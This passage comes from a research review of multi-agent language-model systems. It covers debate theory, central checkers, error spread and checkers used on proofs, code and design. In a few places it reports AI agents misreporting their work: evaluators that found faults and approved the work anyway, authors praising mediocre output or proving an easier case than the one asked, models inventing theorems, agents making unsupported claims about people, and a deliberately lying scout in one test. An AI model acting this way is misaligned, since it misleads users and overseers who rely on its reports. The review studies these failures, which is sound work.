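| 1 | 28.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| Average | | 60% | 64.2% |

The average belief is still 60%, as the theorem requires. The vote has become slightly less accurate because all three agents have seen the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. If the agents are easier to sway, with starting tallies of 0.6 and 0.4, the average belief is still 60%, but the second vote is right only 62.6% of the time.

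The proof assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each reads only its neighbours in a line or a ring, because the agents then see different answers. The proof also assumes that right and wrong answers count equally. Agents in the model tally answers and ignore the reasoning, so a correct derivation has no more influence than a guess, and it's not very surprising that discussion adds nothing. The theorem is most useful as a baseline, because anyone who expects debate to help has to say which assumption fails.

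The agents' average accuracy changed little in most of the experiments, but the published figures seem to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right on its own. After one round of debate, the average was 54%, and it later settled near 49%. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 87% to 77% and then to about 73%. A martingale would not fall like this, so reading the other answers seems to have lowered accuracy in these tests, for reasons the martingale model does not include.

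### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compared the two theories in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

In Hu's model, what an agent writes depends on a hidden "concept", roughly a way of understanding the question. An agent that reads the other responses gives each possible concept a weight proportional to

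P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept)

Suppose two agents argue vaguely for the wrong answer, and each of their responses is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. A third agent gives a clear derivation that is ten times as likely under the right concept. If the two concepts start out equally likely, the three responses together make the odds 10 to 4 in favour of the right one, even though the wrong answer wins the vote two to one.

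Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a vote on the first answers if at least one first response fits the true concept better than any other. They also assume some technical conditions, and that once the concept is fixed, an agent's next response doesn't depend on what the others wrote.

The theorem depends on the condition about the first response. An agent must give the right answer, and its response must also move the other agents towards the truth. If they find a fluent but false derivation ten times as convincing, the same arithmetic leads them to the wrong answer. The theorem therefore covers tasks where agents can recognise a good argument they failed to produce, which is also the condition that makes checking easier than solving.

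Yoa and colleagues conclude that the theories describe different situations and that agents should debate only when debate is likely to help. In their system, one agent answers alone and consults others only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. The system used about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tally model but give confident answers more weight. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round.

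In the three-agent example, if each right answer adds 2 to the tally and each wrong one adds 1, the expected belief in the right answer after one exchange is 66% instead of 60%. If the agents are more confident in the wrong answers, so that those add 2 and the right ones add 1, it falls to 53%. Weighting answers by confidence helps only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right, and language models often state high confidence in wrong answers.

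Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models to give accurate confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores. They also sampled ten first answers and started each debate with the five most varied. With both changes, debate beat a vote on every set of questions, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The vote seems to have used the untrained models, so some of the gain may come from the training. But models trained only to combine answers, without the confidence scores, did worse in nearly every case.

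Choosing varied first answers changes where the debate starts but not the martingale. For Qwen, the share of questions where at least one of the five answers was right rose from 79% to 91%. Drawing ten answers instead of five would explain much of that increase. In ordinary debates, variety among the first answers barely predicted the gain, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.02.

### Agents that differ

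Using different models doesn't by itself change a group's average accuracy during debate. In the tally model, agents that all read one another move towards the group's average, and the effect on accuracy depends on which agents move furthest. If one agent is right 80% of the time and has a total tally of 8, and another is right 40% of the time and has a tally of 2, the better agent moves less and their average accuracy rises from 60% to 63% after one exchange. If the tallies are swapped, it falls to 57%.

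In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on professional exam questions with up to ten options. After three exchanges, accuracy had risen from the first vote's 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering, from 60.8% to 66.7% in law and from 92.2% to 94.2% in mathematics.

But much of this gain may come from looking at the question a second time, since DeepSeek-R1 improved almost as much by reviewing its own answer without the other models. In engineering, this self-review raised its accuracy from 58.4% to 78.3%. Across the eight subjects, the three-model debate's final accuracy was between 0.1 points below and 2.5 points above that of DeepSeek-R1 working alone, and the debate used three times as many calls.

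### A check on the final choice

A vote can also be wrong when one of the agents has the right answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the difference between a debate and a vote on the first answers into three parts:

gain = (right minority answers that the debate rescues) + (right answers that first appear during the debate) − (right votes that the debate overturns)

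In their version of the tally model, each candidate answer gets extra weight from evidence in its favour, so the assumption that right and wrong answers count equally no longer holds. Belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than its existing share of the tally.

To test whether models respond to evidence in this way, the researchers took real arguments for right and wrong answers, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the arguments in length. In all four combinations of model and question set, sound arguments made the model favour the right answer more than faulty arguments did, so the agents were responding to more than the number of votes for each answer.

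The gains were modest. An agent chose the final answer after seeing the vote. When it did this straight after the first round, average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.5%. After two or three rounds of debate, accuracy was about 78.4%, so the debate itself added roughly two points.

Discussion also led agents to abandon right answers. In one test with four agents and 300 questions, at least one agent started with the right answer on 84.0% of the questions, and the first vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76.3%, but the share of questions on which any agent had the right answer had fallen to that same 76.3%.

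A model that picks the final answer can also make results worse. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) studied debates among three different models and found that the minority was right in about one in four split cases. A language model judge picked many of these correct minority answers, but it also overturned so many correct majority votes that accuracy fell. A small statistical model trained on the debate logs overturned the majority less often, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct.

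### Agreement on a wrong answer

Some systems stop a debate as soon as all the agents agree. Wang and colleagues measured how often this rule would end a debate on a wrong answer. Their three models disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. By the end of the debate, they unanimously supported a wrong answer on 469 of these, or 23.9%. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. Most of these errors, 278, came right after the first exchange.

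The models had agreed on a wrong answer from the start on another 117 questions, bringing the total to 586 unanimous errors. They were unanimously right on 3,434 questions, so about one in seven unanimous answers was wrong.

Wang and colleagues attribute the 469 errors to social reinforcement, but the count alone doesn't establish this. It includes questions that two of the three models got wrong at the start, which a plain vote would also have got wrong. It may also include some that no model ever answered correctly. Overall accuracy rose during the same debates, so they corrected more errors than they introduced. But they also removed the disagreement that could have warned a user.

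### Withholding an answer

As a remedy, the researchers propose a rule for when to hand a question to a person. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and a program averages them. Using a separate set of questions with known answers, the program sets a threshold low enough that the right option's average probability meets it about 95% of the time. For a new question, it keeps every option that meets the threshold. If only one remains, the system gives that option as its answer. Otherwise, it passes the shortlist to a person.

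This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the shortlist contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones and the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance. It doesn't mean that 95% of the answers the system gives by itself are right.

At the end of the debate, the rule flagged 480 of the 586 unanimous errors (81.9%). It also withheld 31.9% of the unanimous right answers, or about 1,100. A person would therefore have to review more than two right answers for every wrong one caught.

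The cost varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Unanimous wrong answers withheld | Unanimous right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |

In law, an option stayed on the shortlist with a probability as low as 0.3%, so the average shortlist had seven of the ten options and the system hardly ever answered. In mathematics, the threshold was 26%. The models were usually right in mathematics, but when they agreed on a wrong answer, their confidence was high enough for it to pass the rule.

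A much simpler rule, withholding any answer with an average probability below 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors and withheld 26.8% of the right answers. The main advantages of the more complicated rule are the guarantee and the shortlist.

Debate can make the agents' confidence less useful for such rules. When Wang and colleagues raised the target from 95% to 99%, the average chemistry shortlist grew during the debate, from 7.1 to 8.3 options. The agents had become surer of their remaining mistakes, so the program had to lower its threshold to keep the right answers on the list.

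### Do larger models conform more?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that larger models conform more and correct fewer errors. They generated 5,760 loan applications and had four agents decide on each one in turn. The agents had roles such as risk manager and consumer advocate, and each saw the decisions and reasons of those before it. With small models, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

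Changing the order of the same four roles changed the large models' approval rate by at least 14 points, which suggests that later agents followed the first one even where they would have decided differently alone. This is better evidence of conformity than high agreement, because capable agents may reach the same decision independently.

But the order mattered less for large models than for small ones, which doesn't fit the argument that scale makes the problem worse. The paper gives the range of approval rates as 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones in one passage, but as roughly 28 and 14 in others. The agents also spoke in a chain, once each, so the first agent never had to defend or reconsider its decision. The models date from 2024, and the applications were artificial.

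Some results suggest the opposite. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once, and the stronger model gained more from it in 14 of 21 settings. As with DeepSeek-R1, a second look explains part of the gain, since the agents were more accurate after debate than after self-review in only 9 of the 21 settings. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found no gain from debate with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting one with the newer Qwen3-4B, which is only slightly larger. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, described in an earlier section, failed attempts also misled the strongest models least.

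The totals reported by Wang and colleagues imply that all three models ended on the right answer for at least 1,356 of the 1,963 disputed questions, with at least one model correcting its answer each time. Larger models may well follow one another in approving an answer, but there is little sign that size generally stops them from correcting errors. Their training and the way the team is arranged seem to matter more.

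### When agreement is evidence

Agreement counts as evidence only if agents are more likely to agree when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If they work independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If two of them copy the first, they always agree, and their unanimous answer looks the same but is right only 70% of the time.

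Users can therefore judge a unanimous answer better if they know whether the models agreed from the start. In the debates run by Wang and colleagues, the models began in agreement on 2,195 questions and ended up unanimously wrong on about 5% of them. When they disagreed at first and then reached unanimity, about a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong. Some of the difference arises because disputed questions are harder. A user who sees only the final answers can't tell the two groups apart, but saving the first answers makes this possible and takes almost no effort.

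Even agreement before any discussion is weak evidence if the agents share a false belief. Copies of one model often do, and models from different companies can too, as the last section showed. Agreement after discussion is stronger evidence when it is based on a check that would have come out differently if the answer were wrong, such as repeating a calculation or, in the shop's case, looking at a refund row.

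## Experiments: whole systems with and without a central checker

In a debate, every agent can criticise every other, but many working teams instead send everything through an orchestrator. Researchers test whether this central check is worthwhile by giving the same tasks to whole teams and to a single agent.

### Five layouts on six benchmarks

In the largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and the four team layouts described in the first section. The paper's current version covers 260 configurations, each combining a layout, a benchmark and a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Most teams had three working agents. All layouts had the same tools and task prompts.

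The table shows average success rates. Those in the last two rows are averages over nine models, each of which tried only 20 tasks per benchmark.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
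| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 32% | 28% |

The study's headline results range from an 80.8% gain to a 70.0% loss relative to the single agent. The centralized team scored 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with the single agent's 34.9%, and the independent team scored 17.0% in Minecraft, compared with the single agent's 56.8%.

Much of the contrast comes from whether the work can be done in parallel. Agents can research a company's filings, costs and competitors at the same time, but in Minecraft each step changes the materials available for the next. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

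Centralized teams beat independent ones on every benchmark except the command-line tasks. But averaged over all tasks, centralized teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a single agent.

Centralized teams may also have used more computation than single agents. Kim and colleagues report giving every layout the same budget, averaging 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams. Since the success rates were nearly equal, this would mean that the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. They also took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

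A smaller comparison was less favourable to teams. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using the older model GPT-4.1. Only one of the six scored higher than the single agent on average accuracy, and the difference was within the margin of error. The other five were 2.6 to 11.3 points less accurate and cost more to run.

### Diminishing returns above 45%

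Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents begin to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. An agent that already does well leaves fewer errors for the others to correct, but coordinating them takes just as much work. In the earlier formula, verifier gain also falls when there are fewer errors to correct.

The exact threshold is uncertain. It comes from a regression that predicts success from features of the model, task and team. The researchers call the ceiling their most robust finding because one coefficient stayed significant after they adjusted for the results coming from only six benchmarks. But that coefficient shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well on. The coefficient for diminishing returns was not significant after the same adjustment (p = 0.105).

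The two benchmarks added in the current version give the 45% rule better support, since it fitted 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Chance could have contributed to this fit too, because with only 20 tasks, some models will have scored low alone through bad luck and will then seem to gain from a team, while lucky ones will seem to lose. The rule also has exceptions, such as the office tasks, where decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

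The whole formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. An earlier version of the paper, with four benchmarks and 180 configurations, reported 0.513. The current formula picked the best layout for 87% of held-out configurations, but it did worse on three newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best at web research, with 56% success. Hybrid teams reached 39% to 44%, and with each model a centralized or decentralized team did better.

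### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and centrally coordinated ones only 4.4 times. The first figure can't be a ratio of failure rates, though readers often take it to mean that a team without a central checker makes 17 times as many mistakes as one agent. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often.

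Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The task-level factor compares final error rates:

task-level factor = team's error rate / single agent's error rate

The 17.2 and the 4.4 are both trace-level factors, which come from an analysis of the tokens in the transcripts. They are estimates of how coordination failures compound as agents work, or roughly the extra work those failures cause. The last column below gives the ratio of failure rates, calculated from the published success rates.

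| Layout | Average success | Trace-level factor | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and centralized teams failed about as often.

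The confusion comes partly from the paper's earlier version, which gave the same 17.2 but defined it as a ratio of error rates. Other researchers have used it that way. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both numbers alongside a theorem about how much more often a team fails than one agent. According to that theorem, n independent agents fail at most n times as often as one, even if a single bad subtask ruins the result, so a team of three could fail at most three times as often.

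Even as a trace-level measure, 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent teams have the highest factor for how coordination failures compound, yet they had no such failures in a separate count of error types, because their agents never communicate. The researchers also used a single value for each layout across all benchmarks, so in the regression the factor can reflect any other difference between the five layouts. The factor by itself did not significantly predict success.

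In the study, independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while the three layouts in which agents communicate made 22.7% fewer on average. The largest reduction was 31.4%, on financial analysis, where the answers are numbers that another agent can check.

### Checking and the orchestrator's other jobs

Kim and colleagues attribute the lower error amplification in centralized teams to the orchestrator, which cross-checks the agents' work before combining it. But an orchestrator also divides up the task, passes findings between agents, decides when to stop and can overrule the agents. Independent teams have none of this, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of checking.

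In the shop's case, an orchestrator could prevent the refund error by telling the author how the table stores refunds, without checking any work. It could also miss the error and still improve the forecast by assigning the rest of the work sensibly.

The types of error give some clues:

| Type of error | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
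| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failures | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

A checker should reduce contradictions, but the largest reduction was in omissions of earlier information. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator's synthesis of the findings. An agent can reduce omissions by gathering the findings in one place, without judging whether any of them are right.

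Decentralized teams, which had no central checker, beat the centralized ones on four of the six benchmarks. This suggests that communication matters more than having one agent in charge, though peers also check one another. Both layouts took more than twice as many turns as the independent one, so some of their advantage over it may come from the extra attempts.

Some teams mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company. On web research, the mixed teams for all three companies did better with the weak model as orchestrator and the strong one as the workers. A team with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 as the workers succeeded on 42% of tasks, and swapping the roles lowered this to 37%. If the orchestrator's judgment drove the results, the strong model should have been more useful in that role. This is only weak evidence against the value of central checking, because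 the differences were two to five points and the swap replaces three workers but only one orchestrator.

A cleaner experiment would keep the orchestrator and remove only its checks. One version would accept every result, and another would send back as many results as the ordinary orchestrator does, but choose them at random. If the ordinary orchestrator beat both, the benefit would come from its checks and not from its planning or the extra attempts.

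### Following an error through a team

Amplification is easier to measure if researchers plant an error and follow it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen models in six kinds of team, including hierarchical, voting and debating ones. They ran each question with and without the planted error, and another model scored how much the content of each agent's input and output had changed.

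From these scores, they estimated how strongly each agent responds to an error in its input, then combined the estimates along the paths that messages take. In the simplest case, if one agent passes on 60% of a change and the next passes on 50%, 30% of it reaches the end. If a second path carries another 20%, the total is 50%. The full method does this for four kinds of error at once, including factual errors and claims that don't match their source.

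Its predictions put the test conditions in roughly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly. This makes it possible to find the agent that lets errors through. A final score can't identify that agent, because the answer looks the same whether no agent accepted the planted error or several did and a later agent corrected it.

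A central agent can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this like an infection:

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s lists how likely each agent is to hold the error at step t, and A records which agents are connected. The error passes along each connection at rate β, and agents drop it at rate δ. The identity matrix I carries each agent's own value over to the next step. The error grows at first if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how strongly the network can spread an error. For one hub connected to four other agents in both directions, ρ(A) is 2, so the error grows at first unless agents drop it at least twice as fast as it passes along each connection.

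In the paper's experiments, errors quickly reached nearly every agent in teams with a hub. An orchestrator protects the whole team when it rejects a false claim, but it can pass the claim to everyone if it accepts it.

### A bug search with peer review

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described a larger team of 45 agents, all given the same instructions to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate, central arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new.

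With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many per token.

About half of the team's findings, however, were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods produced similar numbers of findings per token. Much of the team's advantage therefore came from choosing where to search, which has little to do with review. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so a developer could gain from using both.

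The experiment doesn't show how much the checks contributed. Anthropic gives no figures for how many submissions the reviewers or the arbiter rejected, or how often their decisions were right. Running the same 45 agents without peer review and having people examine what the arbiter accepted would be a useful comparison.

A bug search also suits a team because the agents hardly depend on one another, so if one misses a bug, the others can still do their work. When Anthropic asked teams of agents to build a computer game, putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad under every set of instructions.

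Agents running on the same model in the same situation often make the same choice without consulting each other. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents working on similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

### When the majority lacks the key fact

Another of Anthropic's tests split the evidence among the agents. Groups of four discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while each of the decisive facts in favour of the better one was known to only one agent. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile.

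Suppose all four agents know three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. If every point counts equally, each agent sees A ahead by three to one. Together they have four points for B and three for A, but they will discover this only if they share what they know and take each other's facts seriously.

Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36% of trials, below chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

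The vote doesn't show whether agents kept their facts to themselves or mentioned them and were outvoted. In either case, adding another voter with the same shared facts would only strengthen the wrong majority. The debates described in the last section also reached unanimous wrong answers, but every agent in those debates had the same question, while here one missing message can decide the outcome. An orchestrator would help if the agents sent it every fact, but not if they sent only their conclusions.

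Agents also shouldn't believe every colleague. In another test, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

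Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting overall cannot fix both problems, because agents fail one test by believing a bad source and the other by ignoring a good one. Still, the same model did best on both. An agent that checks claims against the evidence can reject a lie and accept a fact that only one colleague reports.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In the tests so far, the agents mostly had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator serving all the users. It tested both setups in each of 77 scenarios across four environments, where users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

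Teams whose agents could send messages did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. With the shared budget, Claude Opus 5 teams completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The coordinator knew every user's request and could set priorities among them, so this comparison does not test checking. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without a message channel and 69.5% with one, although teams without the channel could still leave notes in patients' files.

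Agents also made claims about people without having seen any evidence for them. In the group orders and bookings, at least one such claim appeared in 58% of team runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. The exact rates are uncertain because Opus 5 identified the claims and the researchers did not compare its judgments with human ones. They also did not establish that the claims caused the teams' poor results.

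A more specific problem was that agents acted before reading their messages. In each group task, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. That request had been sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. When the request was in view, the final order was much more likely to match it.

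Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed team runs under different rules for who could place the order and when. The table shows how many reruns satisfied the request.

| Rule | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Many failures disappeared when the team tried again with nothing changed, so each fix has to be compared with those reruns. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. A program that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages recovered far more of the failed runs, without checking whether the order was right.

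## Reports from systems in use

Most experiments need tasks with known answers, which rules out much of the work people want agents to do, such as solving open problems in mathematics or writing new software. Some builders who use checkers on such work have described what went wrong and what they changed. Their accounts are weak evidence about causes, because the builders chose which cases to report and rarely ran the same job without the checker. But the accounts cover long tasks, with models from late 2025 and 2026.

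### Checking proofs of open problems

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Experts gave it 18 research projects for which they knew of no published solution, and it completed five. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, so a language model checks them instead of a program that verifies formal proofs.

An and colleagues found that when one session both wrote and checked a proof, the model tended to accept its own arguments, including faulty ones. Even their earliest attempts at QED used separate calls to the same model for writing and checking. The checker could not see how the writer had arrived at the proof, but it still often missed subtle flaws. The researchers attribute this to reasoning habits that the two calls shared. They give no error counts for either arrangement, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

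In the finished system, the checker sees only the problem and the written proof, and works in two stages. First, it compares what the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, because authors sometimes made a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. It also looks up each cited theorem in its source, since models often misquoted theorems or invented them. If the proof passes, the checker then goes through the argument step by step. The author has to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, and the checker searches these steps for words like "clearly" that may hide a gap. An and colleagues split the work because a checker told to examine everything at once missed critical problems.

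With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. This is a very good record, but the sample is small. If one in six accepted proofs were wrong, 17 correct ones in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. Several of the 17 probably also came from a single project on fluid equations, which contained many separate problem statements. The researchers don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were right, so the share of correct proofs that the checker accepted is unknown, and it may have been very strict.

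An and colleagues blame shared habits for the early failures, but every successful run used the same model as author and checker, even though QED can mix models from three companies. The final check was more independent only because the checker had a separate context and a list of specific tests. A better model may also have helped, but the researchers don't say which one they used in their earliest attempts.

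They tested the system with parts removed on two probability problems. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. Without the marked steps, the author proved the easier half of a result and only sketched the harder half. No trial put the author and checker in one session or merged the two stages of checking, so the effects of these separations remain untested. Each extra variant would have given the volunteer mathematicians more proofs to read.

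One project also showed that a checker that compares a proof with the problem, however good, can't tell that the problem itself is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and approved a solution that met the experts' conditions, but the experts recognised it as a degenerate case that their conditions were too weak to rule out. They tightened the conditions, and QED found a solution that met the stricter version.

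### Making an evaluator stricter

The checker in Anthropic's application-building setup also had to judge matters that are less clear-cut than whether a proof is valid, such as whether a design looked generic. Prithvi Rajasekaran, the engineer behind the setup (InfoQ, 2026), reports in Anthropic's account that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, especially in visual design.

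Using a separate Claude agent as the evaluator did not solve this at first. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then decided they weren't important and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, though it still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

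Rajasekaran argues for separate agents because making an evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an author critical of its own work. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 ranked its patches well in a fresh session, which is compatible with this argument because a checker can rank work correctly and still pass too much of it. Stricter instructions may be enough to fix that, but they may also make the checker reject more good work, and Rajasekaran's account has no figures for false alarms.

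Rajasekaran also asked the full setup and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full setup's games were playable. However, the full setup cost over 20 times as much and also had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into a 16-feature specification, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

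A later run, with Opus 4.6, gives better evidence for the evaluator itself. The author agent built a music program and tested it before handing it over. The evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After another round of work, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The author had let both faults through, but the evaluator was told to look for such gaps, and the account doesn't show whether the author would have found them with the same instructions.

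Some of the improvement came before any checking. In the design work, both agents received the grading criteria, and even the first drafts were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. Huang and colleagues also found that a fuller first prompt could improve the results more than a review. Later rounds didn't always help, and Rajasekaran often preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one.

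With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for many tasks that the agent doing the work could now do reliably alone. It remained useful for tasks near the limit of the model's ability, as the formula for verifier gain predicts.

### Code review at OpenAI

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system at OpenAI, an agent that reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with extra training for reviewing. It can also read the whole codebase and run code. In tests with GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

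Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. They want it to make a comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worthwhile if it has more than a 31% chance of being correct. If a correct comment would save only ten minutes, the chance has to be above 83%. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out many small bugs that it suspects, so a lack of comments doesn't mean the code is correct.

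The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on people's code. These are the closest figures to a false-alarm rate in actual use, but they don't measure it directly, because engineers may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem or accept a mistaken one. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments as wrong, then discovering after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to do so for code they didn't maintain.

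The figures also leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed. Engineers might act on the same share of comments from a reviewer that finds 90 of 100 bugs as from one that finds only ten.

Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The model found a smaller share of the problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and reducing its reasoning hurt its performance more on Codex's code. This could be because the model overlooks its own errors, or because the bugs that remain in Codex's code are harder to find. The test can't include bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed, which are the ones most likely to reveal a shared blind spot.

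Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's code. The 46% and 53% figures support this for the comments it makes, but the results on known bugs are less reassuring. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes later. This is a better sign that the reviews help, but they give no number, and other tools may have improved at the same time.

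OpenAI now reviews every internal pull request this way, and Trębacz reported that some people had started to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. If they then check code less carefully, the company could release bugs that a person would have caught, even if the reviewer finds many others.

### A research group's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

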